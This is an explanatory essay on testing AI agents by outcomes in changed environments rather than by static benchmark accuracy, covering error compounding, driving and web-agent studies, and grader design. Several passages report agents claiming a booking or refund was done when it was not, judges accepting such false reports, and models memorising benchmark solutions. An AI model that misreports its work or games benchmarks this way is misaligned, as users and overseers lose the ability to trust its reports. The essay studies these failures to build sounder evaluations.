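# Testing AI agents by what they achieve in changed environments, compared with accuracy on fixed benchmarks

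## Agents, environments and the two kinds of test

An AI agent is a system, now usually a language model with some software around it, that works towards a goal over several steps and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies use agents to repair code, operate websites and deal with customers. The older way to test language models was to ask them a fixed list of questions and count the right answers, which leaves out most of what an agent does. Testers can instead give the agent a job in a working environment and check afterwards whether the job is done. They can also change the environment so that a method that used to work fails, and see whether the agent still reaches the goal.

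Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, in their report on an expert workshop, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026), found no consensus on what counts as an agent, and they prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. Some definitions require tool use, some require the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some also require continual learning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They consider a system more agentic when its environment is more complex, when it needs less supervision, or when the model itself, rather than a fixed program, has more control over the order of the steps. For test design, it matters much more whether the system's outputs change the input it receives next than whether it is called an agent.

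### One refund, tested twice

Suppose an online shop refunds any item within 30 days of delivery, to the card the customer paid with. A customer received a kettle 19 days ago and wants her money back. A tester can turn this into a multiple-choice question: under the policy, should she get (a) a refund to her card, (b) store credit, (c) an exchange, or (d) nothing? The answer is (a), and a model given the policy will very probably pick it.

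The same case can be given to an agent as a job. The customer writes, "I'd like to send the kettle back." The agent has the written policy and tools to find a customer's orders from her email address, open an order and issue a refund. It finds two kettle orders, one from last year and one that arrived 19 days ago. The agent has to work out which kettle she means, compare the delivery date with the policy, refund the right item in the right amount to the right card, and tell her. The multiple-choice question required none of this work because its author had already found the order and counted the days, so a system that knows the policy well enough to answer it could still refund the wrong kettle.

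Most of the vocabulary of agent testing fits this example. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on and observes: the order database, the shop's software, the policy document and also the customer. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and passes its actions to the environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same line, between the world an agent interacts with and the infrastructure that hosts the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating model and harness together, which means that the same model in a different harness is, for testing purposes, a different agent. (Engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", the software that runs the tests. That is a separate thing.)

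The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: the search, the two orders it returned, the model's reasoning, the refund call and the closing message. That message may well read "Your refund is on its way" even if no refund was made. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the user a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The *grader* is the procedure for deciding whether the attempt succeeded. For the kettle, it could compare the shop's final database with the expected one, which has one refund on one order and no other changes.

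Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built almost exactly this test in *τ-bench*. Its retail part has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The agent can read and change the database only through 15 tools. It must follow a written policy while talking to a customer played by a second language model. The grader checks that the final database matches the correct one and that the agent's replies gave the customer the information she needed. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the designers ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the customer's hidden instructions until no ambiguity remained. They concede that an agent can still pass while breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

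In some tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, as when the kettle arrived 45 days ago. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, includes such tasks, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) separates them from the τ²-bench tasks where the agent must make a correct change. An agent that crashed immediately would also leave the database unchanged, so a grader for refusals has to check what the agent told the customer as well, as τ²-bench does.

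### Two scores

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, write a task as a triple $(I, E, G)$: an instruction, an environment and a grader. For the kettle, $I$ is "handle this customer's request under the shop's policy", $E$ is the shop in its starting state with the customer waiting, and $G$ is the check on the final database and the replies. $I$ and $G$ together settle what the agent must achieve, and $E$ settles the conditions under which it must do so. A tester can therefore change the conditions and leave the goal alone. In the same notation a trajectory is

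$$\tau = \big(o_0, (r_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=1}^{T}\big).$$

The agent starts from $o_0$, the instruction together with its first view of the environment. Each of the $T$ steps after that adds reasoning $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and the resulting observation $o_t$.

The two ways of testing produce different quantities. A static benchmark consists of inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with reference answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. If $f(x_i)$ is the system's answer to input $x_i$, its *static accuracy* is the mean

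$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For an agent $\pi$ (model and harness), *outcome success* on a task is the probability that the grader accepts the state which the agent's actions produce:

$$S = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi(I,E)}\big[G(\tau, E) = 1\big].$$

The grader here has access to both the trajectory and the environment, so it can also check how the agent reached the result if the goal requires that. A tester estimates $S$ by running each task several times and taking the fraction of accepted attempts, then averages over tasks. Papers usually report the result as pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Repetition is necessary because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In τ-bench, every run of a task starts with the same database and customer instructions, but differences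 in the sampled wording of the messages can change the result.

The formulas differ in their inputs, not really in randomness, since a model may also answer a multiple-choice question differently on a second try. In a static test, every $x_i$ exists before the test begins, and no answer changes the next question. In an outcome test, nobody can write the inputs down in advance, because what the agent reads at its fifth step depends on its first four actions. A test can have many turns and still be static. Yao and colleagues mention older dialogue benchmarks that tested a system on conversations collected beforehand, so the customer's next message was the same whatever the system had just written.

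### Distribution shift

Test results are only useful if they carry over to other situations. The standard worry is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it now meets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it for a static task as $\mathcal{D}^{tr}(X,Y) \neq \mathcal{D}^{te}(X,Y)$, meaning that inputs and answers follow one joint distribution in training and another at test time. For an agent, this shift can arise in two ways.

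One is that the world changes. The shop updates its software, and the refund tool now rejects any call without a reason code. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this kind of drift in tool interfaces among the main forms of shift that agents face. The customer and the policy stay the same, but the environment $E$ has become $E'$.

The other source is the agent's own behaviour. If it refunds last year's kettle by mistake, it now faces an order history with a wrong refund to reverse. No question in the static test contained that situation, and a competent clerk would hardly ever have produced it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for systems that learn by copying an expert, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Training and testing on the expert's records covers $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states the expert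 visits. In use, the system meets $d_\pi$, the distribution of states it visits when it acts for itself. Even if nothing else in the world changes, the two distributions differ as soon as the system makes a mistake, and its errors can then compound.

Research on predictive models makes a related distinction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls shifts exogenous when they come from outside the model, as with an ageing population, and endogenous when they follow from decisions or actions that result from deploying it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls the second kind "auto-induced" and gives the example of a recommendation system that changes the mix of its own users. These cases go a little further than the example of the wrong kettle. A lenient refund agent might in time attract more doubtful claims, which would change the population of customers.

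Some researchers would not call the wrong-kettle case a shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that the field defines the term inconsistently, and they reserve it for changes in the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as how the environment responds to a given action. In their example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations, but there is no shift until random moves replace the rule. On this definition the reason code is a shift, but the muddled order history is not, because it results from how the agent acted. The narrower usage is tidier and probably better for stating exactly what an experiment changed. For judging a test, the wider usage has the advantage of including a danger that exists even when the shop changes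 nothing.

In practice the two sources mix. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that a passive model handles each altered input separately, whereas an altered observation enters a tool-using agent's history and influences every later decision. If the refund tool returns an empty reply, one agent will check the order and another will issue the refund again. The two agents then face different situations, even though the tester made the same change for both.

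A tester can introduce changes in the world on purpose, but cannot schedule the states that the agent brings about in the same way. Those states arise only if the agent is free to act. Any outcome test therefore exposes some of them, even in an unaltered environment, while a static test exposes none.

### Four kinds of test

It follows that "outcome-based" and "under shift" are independent choices. The first concerns what the tester scores, the second whether the tester has deliberately changed the conditions. For the refund, the combinations look like this:

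| | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Static accuracy** | The multiple-choice question in its usual wording | The same question inside a long, rambling email |
| **Outcome success** | The kettle job in the original shop | The kettle job after the refund tool has begun to require a reason code |

Image recognition illustrates the top row. Testing a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs with new photographs of the same sort is a static test without shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a version with shift, in which the training set consists of photographs and the test set only of cartoons. This test is hard but still static, because the classifier gives one answer per picture and no answer affects the next picture.

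τ-bench belongs at the bottom left, since the agent must bring about a result in a shop whose rules and tools stay as they were. For the bottom right, Singh and colleagues took command-line tasks that a capable model had already solved, identified something the successful attempt had relied on, and changed it. A directory that the agent could write to becomes read-only, for instance. Instruction and grader stay the same, so each pair consists of $(I, E, G)$ and $(I, E', G)$. On 87 pairs from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, the average success rate of seven models was 56.2% on the original tasks and 39.8% on the changed ones. They kept only changes that defeated the original reference solution and that a strong model could still overcome, so the drop measures the effect of well-aimed disruptions. Ordinary software updates, many of which would not touch the agent's method at all, might cost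 much less.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots, again holding the task objective and the success criterion constant, and separates changes by their timing. A "static shift" is in place before the attempt starts, and its rules stay the same throughout. A "runtime intervention" arrives during the attempt, at a point that depends on what has happened so far. Despite its name, a static shift can be part of an outcome test. In the shop, a refund tool that has needed a reason code since last week would be a static shift. It would be a runtime intervention if the tool started to need the code just after the agent had promised the customer her money.

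A tester also has to say what the environment has changed from. In the cats and dogs example, it was the training set, which the tester had. Outsiders rarely know what a large language model saw in training, so they can seldom show that a task is new to it. They can, however, compare the agent's performance in the original environment with its performance in an altered one, which is why testers build tasks in pairs.

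That ignorance about training affects outcome tests as much as question lists. If the kettle task is public and the correct order always has the number 1042, an agent that has memorized this can refund order 1042 without opening either order, and a grader that checks only the final database and the replies will accept the attempt. Something similar has happened with SWE-bench Verified, a fixed public set of real programming problems. It is an outcome test, since an agent passes if its repair makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. OpenAI also found signs that models succeed more often on problems they have seen in training, and concluded that rising scores increasingly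 reflect exposure to the benchmark.

The usual defence against such contamination is to keep some tasks back, but Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the agent benchmarks they surveyed had no adequate held-out set. Tabassi and colleagues ask for held-out environments that differ meaningfully from the training conditions. Changing the environment helps because an agent that relies on the stored number will issue the wrong refund if the customer's recent kettle is now order 2215. This protection lasts only until somebody publishes a fixed set of changed tasks, because developers can then train on those too.

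## Why a high benchmark score can hide failure to reach the goal

Suppose a model answers 99% of a benchmark's questions correctly without having seen them before. But a job like the kettle refund takes several decisions in a row, and models with 99% accuracy on single decisions can have very different success rates on the whole job.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Take a task of 50 steps, and assume that every step must be right and that the agent can never repair an error. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, given that all the earlier ones were right, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

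$$S = p^n.$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 50$, the probability of completing a task is about 0.605, so the agent fails about four tasks in ten. Small differences in step accuracy cause large differences in completion rate. At 95% accuracy per step the agent completes about 8% of tasks, and at 99.9% it completes about 95%. It needs roughly 99.8% accuracy per step to complete nine tasks in ten.

A benchmark usually reports only the average accuracy over all steps, which does not determine $S$ even under these strict assumptions. With an error rate of 1%, a 50-step task contains half an error on average. Half of the tasks fail if no task contains more than one error, but only 1% fail if all the errors occur in tasks that go wrong at every step. An average accuracy of 99% therefore allows any completion rate from 50% to 99%, and the 60% figure holds only if errors are independent and equally likely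 at every step.

Real agents sometimes come close to the product rule. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight web agents on 369 tasks, each made up of basic interactions such as setting a filter or dragging a slider. On average, the agents succeeded in 62% of the tasks with one interaction. In tasks with $n$ interactions, their average success rate was within 3.8 percentage points of $0.62^n$ at every length. The grader accepted a task only if every required interaction was right, so the test built in one of the rule's two assumptions.

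The same researchers then trained a small model on single interactions. Its success on single-interaction tasks, on websites it had not seen, rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. By the product rule, whole tasks should have improved a great deal. They went from 38.7% to 39.2%, and on three outside benchmarks the trained agent did worse than before. Its training episodes had mostly ended after one interaction, so it often stopped there. When an untrained copy of the model broke each task into single instructions for the trained one, success rose to 58.1%, against 45.2% for the same arrangement without the training. The single-interaction tasks were themselves interactive, so this is no comparison between a static test and an outcome test. It does show that the parts of a job can improve while the job as a whole does not, since stopping too early is not an error in any of the parts. (Pursuing the wrong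 goal competently is another such failure, which has its own section below.)

Checks on single steps can also miss an error that passes from one step to the next. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a data pipeline whose first step matched a client to a near-duplicate record. The later steps fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it, and each passed its own validation check. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but the refund agent that opens last year's kettle order would fail in the same way, since every later step could be correct for the order it opened.

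### What one mistake can lead to

The product rule only counts whether a task fails. In many jobs, the damage also grows with time because the agent keeps working after a mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on this damage for systems that copy an expert, and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

In the notation of Ross and colleagues, $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the learner $\pi$ acts for $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in a state taken from the *expert's* runs. This is what a static test on recorded demonstrations measures. The result is

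$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

and a short argument leads to it:

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states. The average of these rates is $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert would visit. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
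3. After that mistake the learner may be in a state unlike any in the demonstrations. The measured error rate gives no information about its behaviour there, so the argument assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. That adds at most $T$.
4. The extra cost is then at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$.

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from how long its consequences last. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows up to 25 units of extra cost out of a possible 50. If the grader only records pass or fail, the second factor drops out. The probability of any mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, here 50%, so the probability of completion is at least 50%, as in the previous calculation.

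The bound is a ceiling, and one may ask whether real systems ever get near it. Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it has to rely on its own previous output, one error makes the following items wrong too, until a second error happens to cancel the first. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes is

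$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

A system with a 1% error rate on prepared inputs can make about 9.4 mistakes over 50 items when it runs on its own, instead of the 0.5 expected from its static error rate. Its accuracy then falls from 99% to about 81%.

Two assumptions produce the square. The error rate comes from the expert's states only, and a mistake may be impossible to recover from. Ross and colleagues also prove what happens without them. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches, and that a single wrong action, followed by expert play, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then

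$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If an expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If some mistakes can't be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with $T^2$. In the shop, $u$ is small while a clerk can still cancel a mistaken refund and larger after the money has been sent. The value of $u$ therefore depends on the shop's systems as much as on the agent. A test on recorded demonstrations measures neither $u$ nor the agent's error rate in the states its own actions lead to.

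The theorem applies to a learner trained only on records of what an expert did. Developers often also train language-model agents on the agents' own attempts, so the training includes some of the situations that the agents' mistakes create. Experiments are needed to measure how much less often these agents succeed on the job than on the prepared questions.

### Driving models scored both ways

Research on self-driving cars has the cleanest experiments, because a simulator lets a tester score the same system both on a fixed benchmark and by what it achieves. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images by copying an automated expert. The offline score was the mean squared difference between a network's steering angle and the expert's on recorded images from expert drives. For the online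 score, each network steered through 25 trips in a simulated town, where both the town and the weather were new to it. The score was the number of trips that reached the destination.

Among the half of the networks with the lowest offline error, the correlation between that error and driving success was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two networks with errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066 completed 36% and 56% of their 25 trips, though some of that five-trip difference may be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for another pair with similar prediction accuracy, in which one network crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which has little effect on an average over all images.

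Leaving out the worse half of the networks probably lowered the correlation, as narrowing a range of candidates usually does. The 0.39 therefore applies to choosing among decent networks. Offline error may still separate decent networks from very poor ones.

Codevilla and colleagues improved the static test without letting the networks drive. When they added noise to the controls during the recorded drives, so that the records included recoveries, the correlation rose to 0.54. It reached 0.77 when they added images from two extra cameras, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These cameras show the road roughly as it would look from a car that has turned off course. This fits the theory, because the error rate then covers some of the states that the learner's own mistakes produce. Changing the error measure also helped. Counting the images in which the error was large relative to the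 required steering angle identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, while squared error did so in 6.

These were small networks in a simple simulator. Five years later, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of score on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded real driving. Under the definitions in *NuPlan* (2021), an *open-loop* test compares the path the planner proposes at each moment with a human driver's, but the proposed path does not control the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the proposed paths, and the planner has to continue from wherever they have taken it. Dauner and colleagues ran 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort, and drops to zero for most serious failures,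 such as a collision with another vehicle.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | fixed rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | fixed rules, tries out several paths | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

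IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, has the lowest open-loop score in the table but drives better than every learned planner. Dauner and colleagues report a negative correlation between the two scores. Calculated from the first six rows, the correlation is about −0.92, but adding PDM-Hybrid weakens it to about −0.55, so it depends heavily on which planners are in the sample.

A developer can double a driving system's static score without changing how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid takes the path from PDM-Closed, keeps the first two seconds, and corrects the rest to resemble human driving. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as before, but the static, open-loop score rises from 42 to 84.

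Open-loop scores can misrepresent how well a planner drives because they don't reflect errors that arise only when it is in control, and because they drop when it makes a safe choice that differs from the human's. One nuPlan scenario shows both problems. PDM-Open scored well because it predicted a path along the lane the human had chosen, but when it had to drive, it extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. IDM lost open-loop points for picking a different lane from the human, but it drove on safely.

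The closed-loop scores also have faults. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated cars around it follow a similar model. That can hardly explain all of IDM's lead over PlanCNN, because IDM still scored higher, 76 to 73, when the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths. PDM-Closed chooses among paths with a scoring rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so part of its score of 92 may reflect a good fit to the benchmark. All of these results come from one simulator.

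### Web and computer-use agents

There is less evidence for agents that operate websites and other software, and the best-known result is easy to misread. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, with people judging the results. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56%, and the other four in about 30% each. Published results on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, had reached almost 90%.

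WebVoyager also tests agents on live websites, so the drop from 90% to 61% does not measure the gap between answering questions and acting. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to WebVoyager's easy tasks and to an automatic judge that often accepted an agent's false report of success. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. Newer agents have since replaced all six agents tested, but an outcome test with easy tasks and a judge that accepts false reports can still overstate an agent's ability as much as a static test can.

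The original Mind2Web benchmark stores copies of web pages and one demonstrated path through them, so an agent cannot explore and has to follow the demonstration. In their tests, Operator, the most successful of the six agents, took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it completed, partly because it explored the site and rechecked its work. A grader that compared every action with the reference would mark many of those steps wrong.

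*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) makes the same objection to tests that compare a phone agent's actions with a reference one by one, because they don't account for other valid paths or for recovery. According to *MobiBench* (2025), a step in a phone task has 2.95 valid actions on average. A perfect agent that chose at random among three valid actions would match a single reference action only a third of the time, so a phone agent's static score can be far too low.

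*OpenCUA* (2025) makes the comparison closest to the driving studies. Its offline test accepts several valid actions at each step, which removes much of the problem that MobiBench describes. The researchers compared the share of correct steps with the share of tasks the same models completed online, with a limit of 15 steps per task. The two rose together and followed a power law, as expected from the arithmetic at the start of this section, since $p^n$ is a power law in $p$ with exponent $n$, the number of steps. The researchers had expected a correlation under a low step limit, because agents that may take more steps can reflect on their errors and undo them. The relation might well be looser without the limit.

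*UItron* (2025) reports both effects on comparable offline and online tasks. In the offline test, models that differed little in step accuracy differed much more in the share of whole tasks they got right, as the product rule implies. Yet the same models consistently did better online than offline, where any wrong step failed the whole task. Online, a model could make a mistake and still finish.

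Static scores in driving and computer use were thus too high for planners that could not cope with their own errors, and too low for agents that took another route or corrected themselves.

### The case for static benchmarks

Defenders of static tests can turn the last point against the arithmetic. If agents repair their mistakes, the product rule is too pessimistic, and a step accuracy of 95% or 99% need not be alarming. A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors, at no cost in steps, and every other error is fatal. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

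$$S = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the completion rate over 50 steps rises from about 60% to 78% if the agent repairs half of its errors, and to 95% if it repairs nine in ten. The objection to the product rule is therefore sound wherever errors are visible and reversible, but the static score can still mislead. An agent with 95% step accuracy that repairs nine errors in ten also completes 78% of its tasks, compared with about 60% for an agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs none. A static test wrongly ranks the second agent higher because neither agent gets a chance to repair an error.

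Cost is a better argument for static tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists ten runs of the 300 live tasks from Xue and colleagues. The runs cost \$171 to \$1,610 each, and all had success rates between 32% and 42%. At such rates, one run has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so separating two similar agents means paying for many runs. A static test with 10,000 questions has a standard error of half a point or less and may cost very little. *OpenCUA* also notes that online tests give only a sparse and noisy signal, with one result per attempt, while an offline test scores every step.

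Static tests are also easier to repeat, because live websites change. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% either no longer worked or had an outdated reference path. A question with a stored page stays the same, which makes it useful for comparing this year's model with last year's but less useful for learning about today's web. Static tests can also cover a wider range of tasks, because each one needs little more than somebody to demonstrate it. Each online task needs its own hand-made check of success, and *MobiBench* notes that most online phone benchmarks therefore cover only a small set of open-source or tightly controlled apps.

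Another argument for static benchmarks is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a broad static score may indicate general ability. *OpenCUA* and Pham-Dinh and colleagues give this some support. Across the ten agents Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between success on whole tasks and success on a single kind of interaction was 0.96 for selecting items and 0.83 for filling in forms. These correlations are high partly because the interactions were themselves parts of the tasks. For typing text, the correlation was only 0.21, so typing scores would have been a poor guide to which agents complete their tasks.

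A correlation between benchmark scores and success at the goal across a wide range of models is also less useful to a buyer, who usually chooses between a few strong candidates. Codevilla and colleagues found their correlation of 0.39 in that situation. The nuPlan results show that the correlation can reverse when the candidates work on different principles, and rankings can also change between a public test and a hidden one. Even a perfect correlation would only rank the candidates, while a shop deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know how often it gets them wrong.

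### Decisions for which a static score is enough

Some systems only give one answer. If the shop wants a model to sort incoming emails into complaints and orders, or to tell a clerk what the refund policy allows, the model takes no later steps that an error could spoil. The shop then cares about accuracy on a fixed, representative sample of real emails, and a simulated shop would add nothing.

A low static score is also enough to reject a candidate if each question has a single right answer. A model that often misreads the refund policy when given all the facts is unlikely to do better when it has to find them itself, so the tester can drop it without running an outcome test. Where several actions are acceptable, a low score may only mean that the model chose a different one from the annotator.

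Engineers developing an agent may want to compare dozens of slightly different versions each week. They can use a static test to filter these versions if they have checked on earlier ones that its score rises and falls with success on whole tasks. The recorded situations in the test should include some in which a mistake has already happened, as with the side cameras. The engineers have to repeat the check after any substantial change in training. If Pham-Dinh and colleagues had relied on single interactions, where the trained agent led by 25 points, they would have picked the wrong version for the three outside benchmarks.

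The remaining case is a short task with very accurate steps. If a task has $T$ steps and the agent errs on each with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of any mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. An agent that errs on 0.1% of the steps in a five-step refund will therefore depart from the correct procedure in at most 0.5% of cases, whether or not it can repair errors. If the shop accepts that rate, it needs no further test of the same job. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is this low takes about 3,000 independently sampled test steps with no errors. The guarantee covers only the situations that the tester sampled. If the refund tool starts to require a reason code, the guarantee no longer holds, because every refund then includes a step that was not in the test.

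## Defining success and checking it

When a static score is not enough, the tester has to check outcomes, which requires a procedure for deciding whether the agent met a goal stated in words. If the goal is "Handle this customer's request under the shop's policy", for example, the tester must decide whether an agent succeeds if it pays the refund in two parts, or if it refunds the right kettle without first asking the customer to confirm. The tester should decide such points before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to decide them in favour of whatever the agent did.

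Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions for a sound test. A test has *outcome validity* if its grader accepts every attempt that completes the task and no others. It has *task validity* if every agent with the ability being tested can do the task and no other agent can. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, and seven in task validity.

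### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | What it can verify | Main cost | What it wrongly accepts | What it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | Records, files and settings after the attempt | Controlling the starting state and listing every acceptable end state | Right states reached by inaction, luck or forbidden means | Valid end states that the author did not foresee |
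| Software tests | How code behaves on chosen inputs | Writing and reviewing the tests | Incomplete code that the tests do not exercise | Correct code that differs in a detail the tests prescribe |
| Comparison with required events | Which changes the agent made, in what order and when | Annotating every task by hand | Wrong content in fields that allow free wording | A different set of changes with the same effect |
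| Rubric (a list of written criteria) | Qualities that people can describe but not compute | Expert time to write and calibrate the list | Work that meets the listed points and misses the purpose | Good work of a kind the list does not provide for |
| Judgement by a language model | The meaning of free text and of long records | Checking the judge against human labels | Confident false claims | Unusual but valid answers |

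The third kind can compare only some of an agent's steps with a model solution, so that agents are not penalised for exploring. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, where people wrote down the minimal set of changes that each task requires. An agent may read any number of messages and calendar entries, because the grader examines only actions that change something. Each of these must match a required action. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model with a rubric compares free text. The grader also checks that dependent actions come in the right order and that timed actions fall within a tolerance window. An agent would presumably fail if it deleted a calendar entry and created a corrected one where the annotators had edited the old entry, even though the calendar ends up the same.

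### A claim checked against the database

In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks an agent to note on her booking that she wants a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and tells her it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might well pass this attempt.

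ThinkingBox, a system for running agents in simulated businesses, gives every attempt a fresh copy of the records and compares the final records with those the task's author expects. In one task, a guest asks for a quiet room. The request must appear on the booking, and the agent must have closed the support ticket with the right resolution. The agent must also tell the guest that her preference is subject to availability. The database doesn't record whether it did, and there are many ways to phrase this, so ThinkingBox uses a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question about the reply.

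In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on the paper's 507-task benchmark. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its attempts. On average across the models, 10.3% of failed attempts included a change that went through but left the database in the wrong state, sometimes while the agent reported success. In another 2.9%, the agent never made the necessary change. In most failed attempts (79.9%), a tool call or lookup failed and the agent did not recover, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

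### A grader for the refund

The same method works for the kettle. Suppose that order 1042 contains the kettle, at \$40, and a set of mugs, and that the policy requires the customer's explicit agreement before any refund. The grader then consists of separate checks, each of which gives 1 or 0. Li and colleagues multiply such checks:

$$G(\tau, E) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(\tau, E),$$

so an attempt passes only if every check does. The table shows the checks for the original task and for a second version in which the right act is to refuse.

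| Check | Kettle arrived 19 days ago | Kettle arrived 45 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | \$40 for the kettle on order 1042, to the original card | None |
| Other orders, items and customers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Agreement | The customer agreed before the agent issued the refund | Not needed |
| Reply | States the amount and the card | Refuses the refund and mentions the 30-day limit |
| Support case | Closed as "refunded" | Closed as "refused, too late" |

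The second row covers forbidden side effects. Without it, an agent that also refunded the mugs would pass. Checking that the customer agreed requires the trajectory, because the database looks the same after a correct refund whether or not she agreed.

The checks don't require the agent to find the order in a particular way, so it may ask the customer which kettle she means or work it out from the delivery dates. The comparison must also ignore fields that differ between equally good attempts, such as the time of the refund, its serial number and the wording of an internal note. If the shop's accountants would not mind two refunds of \$20, the first check should add up the refunds instead of looking for a single entry.

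In the refusal task, an agent that does nothing gets the first two rows right, so the grader requires a reply with the reason and a correctly closed case. A tester can also give credit only if the agent passes both versions, so that an agent that refuses everyone gets no credit.

Each added check is another chance to wrongly reject a correct attempt. If each of the five checks wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts, independently of the others, the grader rejects almost 10% of them.

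The success check may have to change along with the environment. If the refund tool now requires a reason code, a correct refund record contains a field that the stored database lacks, so an exact comparison would fail every agent. Checking only the properties that matter to the goal avoids this. Success is harder to define if the refund tool is out of service and the policy lets clerks send a written request to the accounts department instead. An agent that sends the request has arguably reached the goal, but by a route that nobody needed in the original shop. The tester has to decide beforehand whether this counts as success, and apply the same rule in both versions.

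### Correct work that graders reject

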